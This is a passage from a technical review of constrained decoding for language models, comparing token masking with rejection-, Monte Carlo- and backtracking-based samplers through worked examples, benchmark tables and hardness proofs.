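Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, ran a simple test on the smallest version of GPT-2. The mask allowed only two kinds of sentence, those that begin with "It" and those that begin with a set phrase. The phrase grew from "The" to "The first" to "The first rule of Fight Club is". A longer phrase is rarer, so a sampler that follows g should produce it less and less often. The researchers drew 200 masked sentences for each phrase:

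| Set phrase | Expected number of sentences with the phrase for each "It" sentence | Number under the mask |
|---|---|---|
| The | 10.10 | 1.2 (110 to 90) |
| The first | 0.11 | 1.7 (126 to 74) |
| The first rule of Fight Club is | 0.00000126 | 1.27 (112 to 88) |

The expected ratios come from Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and newer model, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-2. In the first row, a one-word phrase should cause little distortion, yet GPT-2's ratio is about an eighth of the expected one, probably because the two models differ in how often they begin a sentence with "The". That difference can't explain the other rows, because the expected ratio falls by a factor of eight million from the first row to the last, while the masked ratio doesn't fall at all. The three masked ratios differ from one another by no more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

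The ratio stays the same because the program chooses between the two kinds of sentence only once, at the first token, according to GPT-2's probabilities for "The" and "It". A longer phrase adds forced words after "The" but doesn't affect that choice. Going by Llama's ratio, a sampler that follows g would write a Fight Club sentence about once in 800,000 tries, whereas the masked program did so more than half the time.

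The same thing happens in the PyTorch example from the first section, where the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, was about 96 times as probable as `matrix_power` without a mask. Li and colleagues report that under a mask `matrix_power` comes out 57.70 per cent of the time and the correct name only 20.12 per cent, so masking changes the odds between these two valid names by a factor of about 275. The model begins with "matrix" about 60 per cent of the time, which the mask allows because `matrix_power` exists. The model then gives 99.59 per cent of its probability to "rank", which the mask forbids, so most of that probability goes to "power".

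The distortion isn't always this large. Li and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, an openly available model, on three kinds of formal-language problem, with 2,000 samples per problem. They compared masking with AdapTrack, their own method, which can go back and change earlier tokens. The KL divergence from the unmasked model was 11.37 with masking and 9.31 with AdapTrack for short string-processing programs, 19.86 and 16.86 for diagrams of sentence structure, and 7.13 and 7.04 for loop invariants, which are logical conditions that help to prove a program correct.

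Each figure includes log(1/Z), which no method can avoid, so the differences of about 2, 3 and 0.1 are how much more distortion masking adds than AdapTrack does. Li and colleagues suggest that masking does well on the loop invariants because the mask forbids a similar share of the probability whichever output the model is writing. But AdapTrack's divergence on those problems was still falling as it drew more samples, so its outputs may have been distorted too.

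A developer can estimate a mask's distortion without another sampler to compare it with. The earlier formula q(y)/g(y) = Z/M(y), together with the fact that M averages Z over masked outputs, gives:

KL(q‖g) = log(average of M) − average of log M.

Both averages are over masked outputs, and the program can compute M from probabilities it already has. In the five-bit example, M is 1/16 half the time and 1 the other half, which gives the same 1.09 bits as before. The estimate can be too low if the sample misses rare outputs with a large M.

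### Whether format restrictions make models reason worse

Most developers who use masks want correct answers and have little interest in the odds between them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that language models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally cause larger losses. Two of their tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names joined together. These are the percentages of correct answers in plain text and in JSON mode:

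| Model | Mathematics, plain text | Mathematics, JSON mode | Last letters, plain text | Last letters, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 7.6 |

Much of this loss has little to do with masking. On the last-letter puzzle, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned. JSON mode accepts the fields in any order, but a schema can require the reasoning to come first. JSON mode often helped on tasks that need little reasoning. For example, Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6 to 84.9 per cent.

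Tam and colleagues also asked for JSON in the prompt without using a mask. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0 per cent of the mathematics problems when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23.4 per cent when the prompt also specified the fields. About 60 per cent of its JSON replies to these problems had parsing errors, which may account for most of the drop. A mask would have prevented those errors.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published by the company behind Outlines, one of the masking programs. He objected that the tests used different prompts for plain text and for JSON mode. One JSON-mode prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. He also questioned the use of a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of plain-text replies, the second model found the correct answer in 57 per cent of cases, while a few hand-written search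 patterns found it in 61 per cent.

Kurt reran the reasoning tests on Llama-3-8B with a prompt that showed the required format, and compared masked with unmasked generation. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated this independently with similar results, then tried GPT-4o-mini. The third task in the table asks for the final arrangement of some objects after a series of swaps. The GPT-4o-mini scores come from prompts without worked examples:

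| Task | Llama-3-8B, no mask | Llama-3-8B, mask | GPT-4o-mini, plain text | GPT-4o-mini, JSON without a mask | GPT-4o-mini, JSON with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77 | 78 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Last letters | 73 | 77 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 41 | 44 | 95.1 | 79.7 | 89.8 |

Kurt concluded that structured generation improves performance. His company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and the gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the rise from 73 to 77 per cent is six more correct answers. His results are better evidence that masking did not harm this model than that it helped.

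On shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy when it wrote JSON with a mask, but it lost more without one. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, the model scored 92.7 per cent in plain text, 69.5 in unmasked JSON and 65.9 in masked JSON. Most or all of the loss in both comparisons therefore came from asking for JSON. The mask reduced the loss in the first comparison and added 3.6 points to it in the second.

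Under greedy decoding with the same prompt, a correct mask can only change replies that would have broken the format, which limits the harm it can do. If the unmasked reply is already valid, the mask never forbids the top-ranked token, so the masked reply is identical. A lenient reader might have found the right answer in some of the invalid replies, but a program that requires JSON could not have used them.

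A grammar can still greatly reduce accuracy if it leaves the model no room to reason. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token and uses the text it has written as working memory. If the grammar allows only a final number, the model has to find that number in a few tokens. *CRANE* (2025) explains theoretically why such grammars weaken reasoning, and proposes adding rules that allow reasoning before the answer. On GSM-Symbolic and FOLIO, two tests of symbolic reasoning, this raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both ordinary masking and unmasked generation.

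As in the earlier equation example, the weakness is in g itself, so a more exact sampler would not help. The developer has to either change the constraint or let the model draft its answer in free text before converting it to the format. Tam and colleagues found that, for most models, drafting first was nearly as accurate as answering in plain text.

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested how well six masking programs, including Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service, enforce 10,000 JSON schemas from real use. It assessed how efficiently they produced valid output, how many kinds of constraint they supported and how good the output was, and it found gaps in the existing programs. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), *JSONSchemaBench* emphasises coverage and efficiency rather than the accuracy of the content, so it does less to settle the dispute about reasoning than its size might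 suggest.

### Whether removing the distortion raises accuracy

If distortion causes errors, a sampler closer to g should make fewer of them, and AdapTrack is one test of this. When the parser rules out a large share of the probability at some step, the program recalculates how probable the earlier tokens should have been and may replace them. In the PyTorch example, it keeps "matrix" less than 1 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability of starting with that word from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. The correction is based only on prefixes the program has already tried and treats all other prefixes as valid, so it approximates g.

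Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Version 2 still offers these functions, but under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`. The prompt made clear which function to call but not which version was installed, and only the parser had the list of valid names. The table gives the percentage of greedy completions that were exactly right for version 2:

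| Model | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 50.6 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7 | 10.3 | 45.4 |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9 | 21.2 | 60.9 |

The largest relative gain is DeepSeek's rise from 11.0 to 50.6, which the paper gives as 360.87 per cent. AdapTrack needed about 60 per cent more calls to the model than masking did. The task suits a more faithful sampler because the models usually choose the right function and get only the form of its name wrong. Once the mask rules out the short name, the most probable valid name is often the right one.

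AdapTrack's gains over masking were smaller on ordinary code. On 1,000 files from GitHub that call the same functions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.6 per cent with masking to 49.3 per cent with AdapTrack. On two standard sets of programming problems, where programs had to pass a type checker, AdapTrack with greedy decoding solved 0.6 to 5 percentage points more of the problems than masking did.

StarCoder2 solved 56.7 per cent of the problems in one of these sets with no mask, compared with 52.1 per cent under the mask and 54.4 per cent with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the type checker. The mask doesn't change a greedy program that the checker accepts, so the checker must have blocked some correct programs. This loss comes from errors in the filter, and removing the distortion can't recover all of it.

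Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, found a less consistent benefit. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, three tasks with strict grammars. The first was to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for the signs of a sign language. The others were to sort the abstracts of scientific papers by field and to find names in news text. All of the methods in this table use a mask, and higher scores are better:

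| Method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.339 | 0.386 | 0.434 |
| Ten samples, keeping the one with the best score | 0.346 | 0.430 | 0.488 |
| Ten samples, with the same score and a correction for masking | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| Ten samples, corrected after every step, with task-specific checks | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |

The score in the second and third rows measures how well the model can reconstruct the input from the output. Both rows use this score, so the difference between them comes mainly from the correction for masking, which slightly improved the results for abstracts and names but made the glosses worse. The method in the last row repeatedly drops weak partial outputs and copies strong ones. It did well on names but far worse than greedy decoding on glosses. The method also checks, for example, whether the output covers the content words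 of the source, so its low result on glosses may come from those checks as well as from closer agreement with the model.

Moving closer to g helps only if the model's own odds favor the better output. Suppose X and Y are the only valid answers. The model starts with "a" 40 per cent of the time and then completes X one time in 20. It starts with "b" 60 per cent of the time and then completes Y one time in 10. Masking returns X 40 per cent of the time and Y 60 per cent. Conditioning returns X 25 per cent of the time and Y 75 per cent, because the unmasked model produces Y three times as often as X. Switching from masking to conditioning therefore raises accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent if Y is correct, but lowers it from 40 to 25 per cent if X is correct.

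A 1B model probably often gets glosses wrong. In other runs by Tuccio and colleagues, greedy masked decoding scored 0.342 on glosses with the 1B model and 0.611 with an 8B model, a much larger gain than any correction achieved. They also trained the 1B model to prefer valid outputs that were probable and preserved the content of the input. With greedy masked decoding alone, the trained model scored 0.554 in the comparison shown in the table. This training changed the model's probabilities, which the sampling corrections could not do because they could at best restore the original ones.

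### Where masking is likely to do harm

Low valid mass causes no distortion at a step that every valid output shares, such as the opening brace of a JSON reply. A drop partway through an output is more worrying if a different start would have avoided it, as after "matrix_" in the PyTorch example. Stating the format in the prompt should raise the valid mass at many steps, but it can't help with a constraint the developer hasn't told the model about, such as the user's library version.

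Constraints that take effect late are harder for a mask, because almost any early token still has a valid continuation. Kim and colleagues also gave the large version of GPT-2 a mask and a limit of 64 tokens, and counted how often its text met various constraints:

| Constraint | Outputs that met it |
|---|---|
| Contain a word of a given length | 89.5% |
| Have a given word at a set position near the start | 43.5% |
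| Have a given word at a set position near the end | 17.5% |
| Contain two given words anywhere | 3.2% |
| Have two given words with a set number of words between them | 0.5% |

Most failed outputs reached the token limit while the mask still allowed more text. The model could always delay the required words, so it often never wrote them. Successful outputs could also be poor. Valid sentences had a perplexity of about 402 under Llama-3.1-8B when a given word had to appear near the start, compared with 70 when the required words could appear anywhere (higher perplexity means the text is harder to predict). The second figure covers only the few outputs that succeeded. GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, whereas a current model could be given the required words in its prompt and would probably use them much sooner.

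Small models are at greater risk because they follow format instructions less reliably and are wrong more often about which valid output is best. In Tuccio and colleagues' tests, the 8B model beat the 1B model on all three tasks under the same greedy masking. But a larger model doesn't remove the distortion. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the TensorFlow functions, and AdapTrack was more accurate than masking at every size.

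The distortion matters most when a developer needs a varied or representative set of outputs, for example to test software, to train another model or to estimate how often a model does something. Greedy decoding returns a single answer, so the odds among the other valid answers do not affect the user. But if someone used the Fight Club mask to collect 1,000 sentences, roughly 560 would be about Fight Club. Each sentence could be fluent and would satisfy the constraint, so checking them individually would not reveal the problem.

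## Sampling methods that restore the conditional distribution

A developer who needs a representative set of outputs must sample from the conditional distribution g. Redrawing whole outputs does this but takes 1/Z draws on average, while masking takes only one draw but distorts the outputs' relative probabilities. Several groups have built samplers that fall between the two. These leave the model unchanged and use extra computation to account for the future validity h of each prefix, which masking ignores. Future validity is the probability that the model will finish validly from that prefix.

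### Why exact conditioning is hard

The correct next-token rule requires h for every allowed token, where h is the sum of the probabilities of all valid continuations. An earlier section described a proof that computing this sum can be intractable even for a simple constraint if the model is complicated. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can also be intractable for a simple model if the constraint is complicated.

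Their model picks each symbol uniformly at random, regardless of the earlier ones. The output must have a fixed length and fit a context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested structures such as program code. All strings of that length are equally likely, so h after a first symbol is the fraction of strings starting with that symbol that are valid. An efficient way to compute h would therefore give an efficient way to count the strings of a given length in any such grammar, and no efficient method for that is known.

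The strings of many practical grammars are easier to count. If a grammar can build each string in only one way, a program can count the strings by working up from the grammar's smaller parts. But Park and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails with a neural language model, because the model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix.

### Remembering which prefixes failed

A sampler that rejects whole outputs uses no information from failed attempts, so it can generate the same forbidden prefix thousands of times. A program can instead record the forbidden prefixes it finds and subtract their probability from later draws.

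The five-bit example, in which the valid strings are 00000 and everything that starts with 1, is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the model's first draw is 00101. It breaks the rule at the third digit. While checking the earlier digits, the parser also finds that no valid string starts with 01. The program can therefore remove two branches, 001 with probability 1/8 and 01 with probability 1/4. It then works backward to update its estimates of future validity, which all started at 1:

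| Prefix | Calculation | New estimate | True future validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 1 | no branch removed | 1 | 1 |
| (empty) | 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 | 5/8 | 17/32 |

The estimates never fall below the true values, because the program subtracts only branches that are certain to fail. For the next draw, the program uses these estimates in the correct next-token rule. The probability of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to (1/2 · 1/4) / (5/8), or 1/5. Twenty strings remain, each with probability 1/20, and 17 of them are valid, so the chance that a draw passes rises from 53 to 85 per cent. If the program rejects the three invalid strings when they come up, the valid ones are still equally likely, so it samples from g exactly.

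Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) call this method CARS in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. They prove that every accepted output follows g and that the acceptance rate never falls as the record grows. Because the first result holds whatever the record contains, the accepted outputs are also independent of one another. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only the prefix where the draw failed. In the example, it would remove 001 but not 01, and would raise the acceptance rate only to 61 per cent.

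The difference between the two is much larger with a real vocabulary. In one program-writing task, Llama-3.1-8B had a 27.7 per cent chance of starting with "(set" and an 8.0 per cent chance of starting with "(check", neither of which could begin a valid answer. One grammar check let CARS remove 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens.

Park and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of record in ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). ASAp draws each output through a mask, so every draw is valid, but the mask reintroduces some of the distortion. With the record in the table, a masked draw would start with 0 one time in five and then have to become 00000, a string that should have probability 1/17. CARS avoids this by rejecting three quarters of the draws that start with 0.

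ASAp makes its first draw exactly as ordinary masking does, so it produces 00000 half the time. It repeats this error on each draw until it produces that string. It then has the valid mass at every step of the path, and all later draws are exact. The tenth draw is 00000 about 6.0 per cent of the time, close to the correct 5.9 per cent. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of draws grows, provided the model almost never writes endlessly. The guarantee covers only the limit, and early outputs can be badly distorted.

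Real tasks have far more paths to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its outputs were correct, compared with 12 under ordinary masking. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69 correct solutions, while masking, which happened to favor the model's most likely answer, produced 363. On some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 draws.

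A partial record can be worse than none. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to write test files for SQLite, a database program. After 100 draws, ASAp's outputs were further from g than those of ordinary masking. This can happen because ASAp lowers its estimates only along paths it has tried, which pushes later draws toward untried paths, whose estimates are still 1 even if they rarely lead to valid outputs.

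CARS avoids this problem but still rejects some draws. It needed 440 draws to collect 100 valid XML files. A version that recorded only forbidden first tokens needed 893, and neither plain redrawing nor adaptive rejection sampling succeeded within 2,000. The benefit of updating the record shrinks over time, because the expected probability removed by each draw never increases. Parys and colleagues suggest freezing the record once updates stop helping. The subtracted probabilities apply only to one prompt, so the method is most useful for generating many outputs from the same prompt.

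CARS works poorly when a violation appears late in the output. If a rule requires a certain word at position 20, the program can't reject anything before then, and each failure rules out only one of a huge number of 19-token beginnings. In one SQL test, no exact method produced 100 valid files from either Qwen model within 2,000 draws.

### Going back part of the way

CARS discards a whole draft because of one forbidden token, even if the rest was good. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* proposes keeping part of the draft, though this causes some distortion. It borrows a step from speculative decoding, a technique for running large models faster in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model determines how many are kept.

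When the program hits a forbidden token, it subtracts the failed prefix from its record, as before. It then compares each token's new probability with its old one, starting from the beginning of the draft. If the probability has not fallen, the program keeps the token. If the probability has fallen to, say, two thirds of its old value, the program keeps the token two thirds of the time. When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for that token from those whose probability has risen.

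Suppose a model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and a rule forbids AA. Subtracting AA lowers the correct probability of an initial A from 1/2 to 1/3. After writing AA, the program therefore keeps the first A two thirds of the time and finishes with AB. Otherwise it switches to B and continues freely. Starting without a record, the methods give these probabilities:

| | AB | BA | BB |
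|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Going back part of the way | 41.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Conditioning | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Some distortion remains because the program reconsiders the first A only after an error. If the model writes AB straight away, the program doesn't reconsider the A, so it keeps the initial A too often.

After an error, masking replaces only the forbidden token, while rejection with a record returns to the start of the output. This method returns to a random point in between, most often a recent one where the model had spread its probability over several tokens.

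*Approximately Aligned Decoding* tested all three on writing without a given vowel. It calls rejection with a record "ASAp", although Park and colleagues' version draws through a mask. Mistral-7B wrote up to 200 tokens for each of 25 prompts, and four AI researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Respects the purpose of the rule (1 to 3) | Model calls per token of output |
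|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Going back part of the way | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| Rejection with a record | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The masked text often satisfied the rule through misspelled words. Its history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a" contained "computionl modeles" and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Rejection scored low because a limit of 2,000 model calls cut many outputs down to a few words, so its score doesn't show that g contains bad text.

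The compromise also worked well for code, with a filter that blocked calls to functions that don't exist. On 233 programming tasks where at least one method changed the output, StarCoder2 15B passed the tests 21.4 per cent of the time without the filter and 22.1 per cent with masking. The compromise raised this to 25.9 per cent with 8 per cent more computation, and rejection with a record raised it to 26.1 per cent with 56 per cent more. Over the whole benchmark, where most outputs didn't change, the pass rate with the compromise was only one percentage point higher than without a filter. The compromise has no parameter that brings it closer to g, so a developer can't reduce its distortion by using more computation on a single output.

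### Running weighted outputs in parallel

Masking produces a valid output y with probability p(y)/M(y), where M(y) is the product of the valid masses at its steps. A program can correct for this by drawing a batch of masked outputs, giving each a weight of M(y), and returning one chosen in proportion to the weights.

In the five-bit example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string has a weight of 1. With a batch of two, the program returns 00000 about 28 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. With a batch of ten, this falls to 7.2 per cent, and it approaches the correct 5.9 per cent as the batch grows. Small batches return 00000 too often because they may consist mostly or entirely of copies of it.

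Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the outputs are still incomplete. The program writes several outputs, called particles, in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by the valid mass at every step. Occasionally it replaces the whole set with a random selection from it, in proportion to the weights, so particles with high weights get copied and those with low weights disappear. In the earlier example, where no word could exceed five letters, a particle ending in "mortg" would lose almost all its weight at the next step, and the program would probably replace it with a copy of one containing "rate".

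Computing the valid mass means testing every token in the vocabulary, which is slow unless the constraint is a grammar with an efficient parser. Lipkin and colleagues showed how to estimate it from a few tests, using their method of redrawing single tokens without repeating a rejected one. The first token that passes goes into the output. The program then continues until a second token passes, which it uses only for the estimate:

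estimated valid mass = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections).

Suppose the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.6 and the only allowed token 0.4, so the valid mass is 0.4. There are three possible runs:

| Run | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reject first, then succeed twice | 0.60 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |
| Succeed, reject, then succeed again | 0.24 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
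| Succeed twice without a rejection | 0.16 | 1/1 = 1 |

The average is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.4, the true value. Individual estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo still converges to g if the estimates are right on average. In most steps the program tests only two or three tokens. On a pattern-matching task, drawing tokens this way took 0.13 seconds per output, while testing the full vocabulary took 6.91 seconds.

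Lipkin and colleagues compared the whole method with simpler ones on five tasks, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | No constraint | Each token drawn as under a mask | Ten whole outputs, invalid ones discarded | Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
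| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

These gains are only partly evidence that restoring the model's odds helps. For molecules and patterns, the test on each token allowed a prefix only if a valid ending existed, and the weights made no measurable difference. On JSON, the test allowed some prefixes that had no valid ending. The score there is the share of valid outputs, so the rise from 0.781 to 0.903 comes from escaping dead ends. For planning goals, the constraint included a simulation that used the correct plan, so the filter supplied some of the answer.

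### Editing a valid output

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, starts from one valid output and changes it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues get the starting point by masking. At each step, their program picks a position in the current output, keeps everything before it and writes a new ending under the mask. It then either moves to the new output or stays with the old one. It moves with probability

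min(1, [p(new) · q(old | new)] / [p(old) · q(new | old)]),

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new output from the old one. This rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, ensures that the sequence of outputs converges to g. The program never needs the acceptance rate Z, because it would divide both p(new) and p(old) and so cancels.

In the simplest version, called Restart, the program discards the whole output every time and writes another from the beginning. Then q(new | old) is p(new)/M(new), and the rule reduces to min(1, M(new)/M(old)). In the five-bit example, the program always moves from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but it accepts a move in the other direction only one time in 16. The table compares this with ASAp and with a weighted choice from a batch. It shows how often each returns 00000, which g produces 5.9 per cent of the time:

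| Masked outputs generated so far | ASAp, latest output | Weighted choice from all of them | MCMC, current output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

All three improve quickly here because there is only one bad path to learn about. ASAp needs less computation per returned output, because it returns all ten outputs to the user, while each of the others uses ten to produce one.

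Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the MCMC distribution never moves further from g as the program takes more steps, provided that the program sometimes restarts from the beginning. ASAp has no such guarantee. But the proof doesn't establish how many steps are enough, and a developer can't tell from the outputs when to stop.

After ten steps, the Restart version had cut the measured divergence to about a fifth of masking's, while versions that kept part of the output had cut it to a little under half. This surprised the researchers, since Restart makes no use of the current output. A likely reason is that masking often goes wrong at an early token, and later edits can't fix that. In the five-bit example, no edit after the first digit can change 00000.

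The researchers then used the outputs as starting files for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered versions of such files. They wanted varied files that would exercise as much of SQLite's code as possible. Rejecting whole outputs was impractical because only 2 of 500 draws were valid. The fuzzer reached 28.26 per cent of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from files produced by masking, 29.91 per cent with files from ASAp, and 33.70 per cent with files from the best version of MCMC.

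That version wasn't the closest to g. Among the three versions of MCMC, those with larger divergence reached slightly more code. Parys and colleagues found something similar on an XML program, where files from masking reached about 7,115 lines of code, compared with 7,965 for MCMC and 7,985 for CARS. Most of the benefit came from correcting the worst of masking's distortion, and going on to exact samples added almost nothing.

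Parys and colleagues also compared several of these methods on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into database queries:

| Method | Queries with the correct result | Outputs drawn per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Redrawing whole outputs | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 57.4% | 1.39 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten particles | 56.7% | 10 |
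| MCMC, ten steps | 56.9% | 10 |

Redrawing, adaptive rejection sampling and CARS all sample from the same distribution, so the small differences in their accuracy are due to chance. All three were about five points more accurate than masking, a gap several times the variation between runs. Redrawing took only about two draws per query here, so a developer may not need a more sophisticated method when a model usually satisfies the constraint.

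### Estimating future validity directly

A program with a good estimate of h for each candidate token could avoid repeated draws by multiplying each token's probability by its estimate and rescaling. The estimate has to differ from token to token, because one number for the whole step would cancel in the rescaling and leave ordinary masking.

Nie and colleagues studied speculative decoding with masks, a combination many companies use. Speculative decoding speeds up generation while reproducing the large model's distribution, including any distortion a mask has already introduced. In 33 combinations of model and constraint, its outputs matched the masked distribution almost perfectly.

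They measured distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When Qwen3-8B had to write strings of balanced brackets at most 16 symbols long and three levels deep, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.996. Without a mask, the model would have written such a string about once in ten million tries. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid replies, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

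To compare estimators, Nie and colleagues used the same bracket rule with a toy model:

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from g | Extra model calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every allowed token (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step ahead, with the current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step ahead, with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four trial continuations for each token | 0.047 | 43.2 |
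| Eight trial continuations for each token | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 0.014 | 0 |

The one-step-ahead estimates use the parser to find which tokens could follow each candidate, then add up those tokens' probabilities. The version that needs less computation uses the probabilities the model has already computed for the current position, as if the choice of token didn't affect what comes next. This worked for brackets, but in a separate test it increased the distortion on all three JSON formats, where one choice can completely change what follows. In the rows with trial continuations, the model continues freely from each candidate several times, and the program counts how many continuations end in valid output.

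Only 988 strings satisfy the bracket rule, so a program can calculate every value of h exactly in advance. The remaining 0.014 is sampling noise. The same approach removed the distortion for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid replies. That covers forms in which each field has a short list of options, but not replies with free text.

Nie and colleagues also prove a bound on the distortion that estimation errors can cause. If every estimate of future validity is within δ of the true value, and next tokens drawn from the masked distribution have an average future validity of h̄, the resulting next-token distribution is at most δ/(h̄ − δ) from the correct one. With an average of 0.5 and errors of at most 0.05, this limit is 0.11. With an average of 0.01, errors of the same size can cause any amount of distortion. The distortion depends on the error relative to the true value, so if every estimate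 is within 10 per cent of the true value, the distance is at most 0.11 however small that value is.

Small values of h are the hardest to estimate that precisely. If a prefix leads to a valid output once in ten million tries, a program needs tens of millions of trial continuations to see even a few successes, and with that many tries it could have obtained a valid output by rejection.

A trained predictor can give an estimate without any trial continuations. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have a desired property. The classifier described earlier, which helped beam search reach a set length, works the same way. Nie and colleagues trained a small network on exact values of h from some JSON formats and applied it to others, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

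Another approach uses a simpler model in place of the language model to look ahead. A hidden Markov model moves at random through a fixed set of internal states and produces a token at each, so everything it produces next depends only on its current state. If a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, can check the constraint, a program can compute the exact chance of a valid ending for every pair of a model state and an automaton state. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues does this with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model, using thousands or tens of thousands of states. The computed chances are exact for the hidden Markov model but only estimates for the language model, and they tend to be inaccurate when almost any continuation quickly breaks the rule. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues add that finite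 automata can't express general context-free grammars, which allow unlimited nesting.

An imperfect estimate used alone gives the wrong distribution, no matter how many outputs the program draws. Sequential Monte Carlo and MCMC can correct this error because they work with any method of proposing tokens that never rules out a valid output. The estimate then affects only how many particles or steps the program needs. A developer can also train the language model itself to make better proposals, which the next section covers.

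## Steering by prompts and by training

The samplers in the previous section leave the model unchanged and do extra computation for every output. A developer can instead change the model's prompt or weights so that fewer outputs fail. Whole-output rejection preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs, but a new prompt or further training can change them, so they may be distorted even when the acceptance rate is high.

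### Why training can't fully replace the filter

Kim and colleagues consider a model that should never write the word "bad". A developer could sample many outputs, delete those that contain the word and train the model on the rest. The trained model would write "bad" less often, but it would probably need a huge dataset, because none of the examples would show what to avoid. Its probability of writing the word would never reach exactly zero (see the first section).

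Some other kind of training might do better, so they asked whether any language model could match g exactly. They proved that, if P ≠ NP, no model that computes its next-token probabilities quickly can do so in general. P ≠ NP is the widely accepted conjecture that for some puzzles, solutions are quick to check but no quick method can tell whether one exists.

The proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. The constraint is that the solution is correct, which is quick to check, so every output under g is a solvable puzzle with a correct solution. If another model had exactly this distribution, one could quickly test whether a puzzle is solvable by feeding the puzzle to that model token by token and checking whether its probability is above zero. The conjecture rules out such a quick test.

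The hardness results in the previous section concern calculating g from the original model. This theorem also rules out training a model to store g in its weights, however long the training takes, as long as the finished model runs quickly. But it covers only the worst case, and a trained model may still come close to g on ordinary constraints.

### Training a proposal and rejecting what fails

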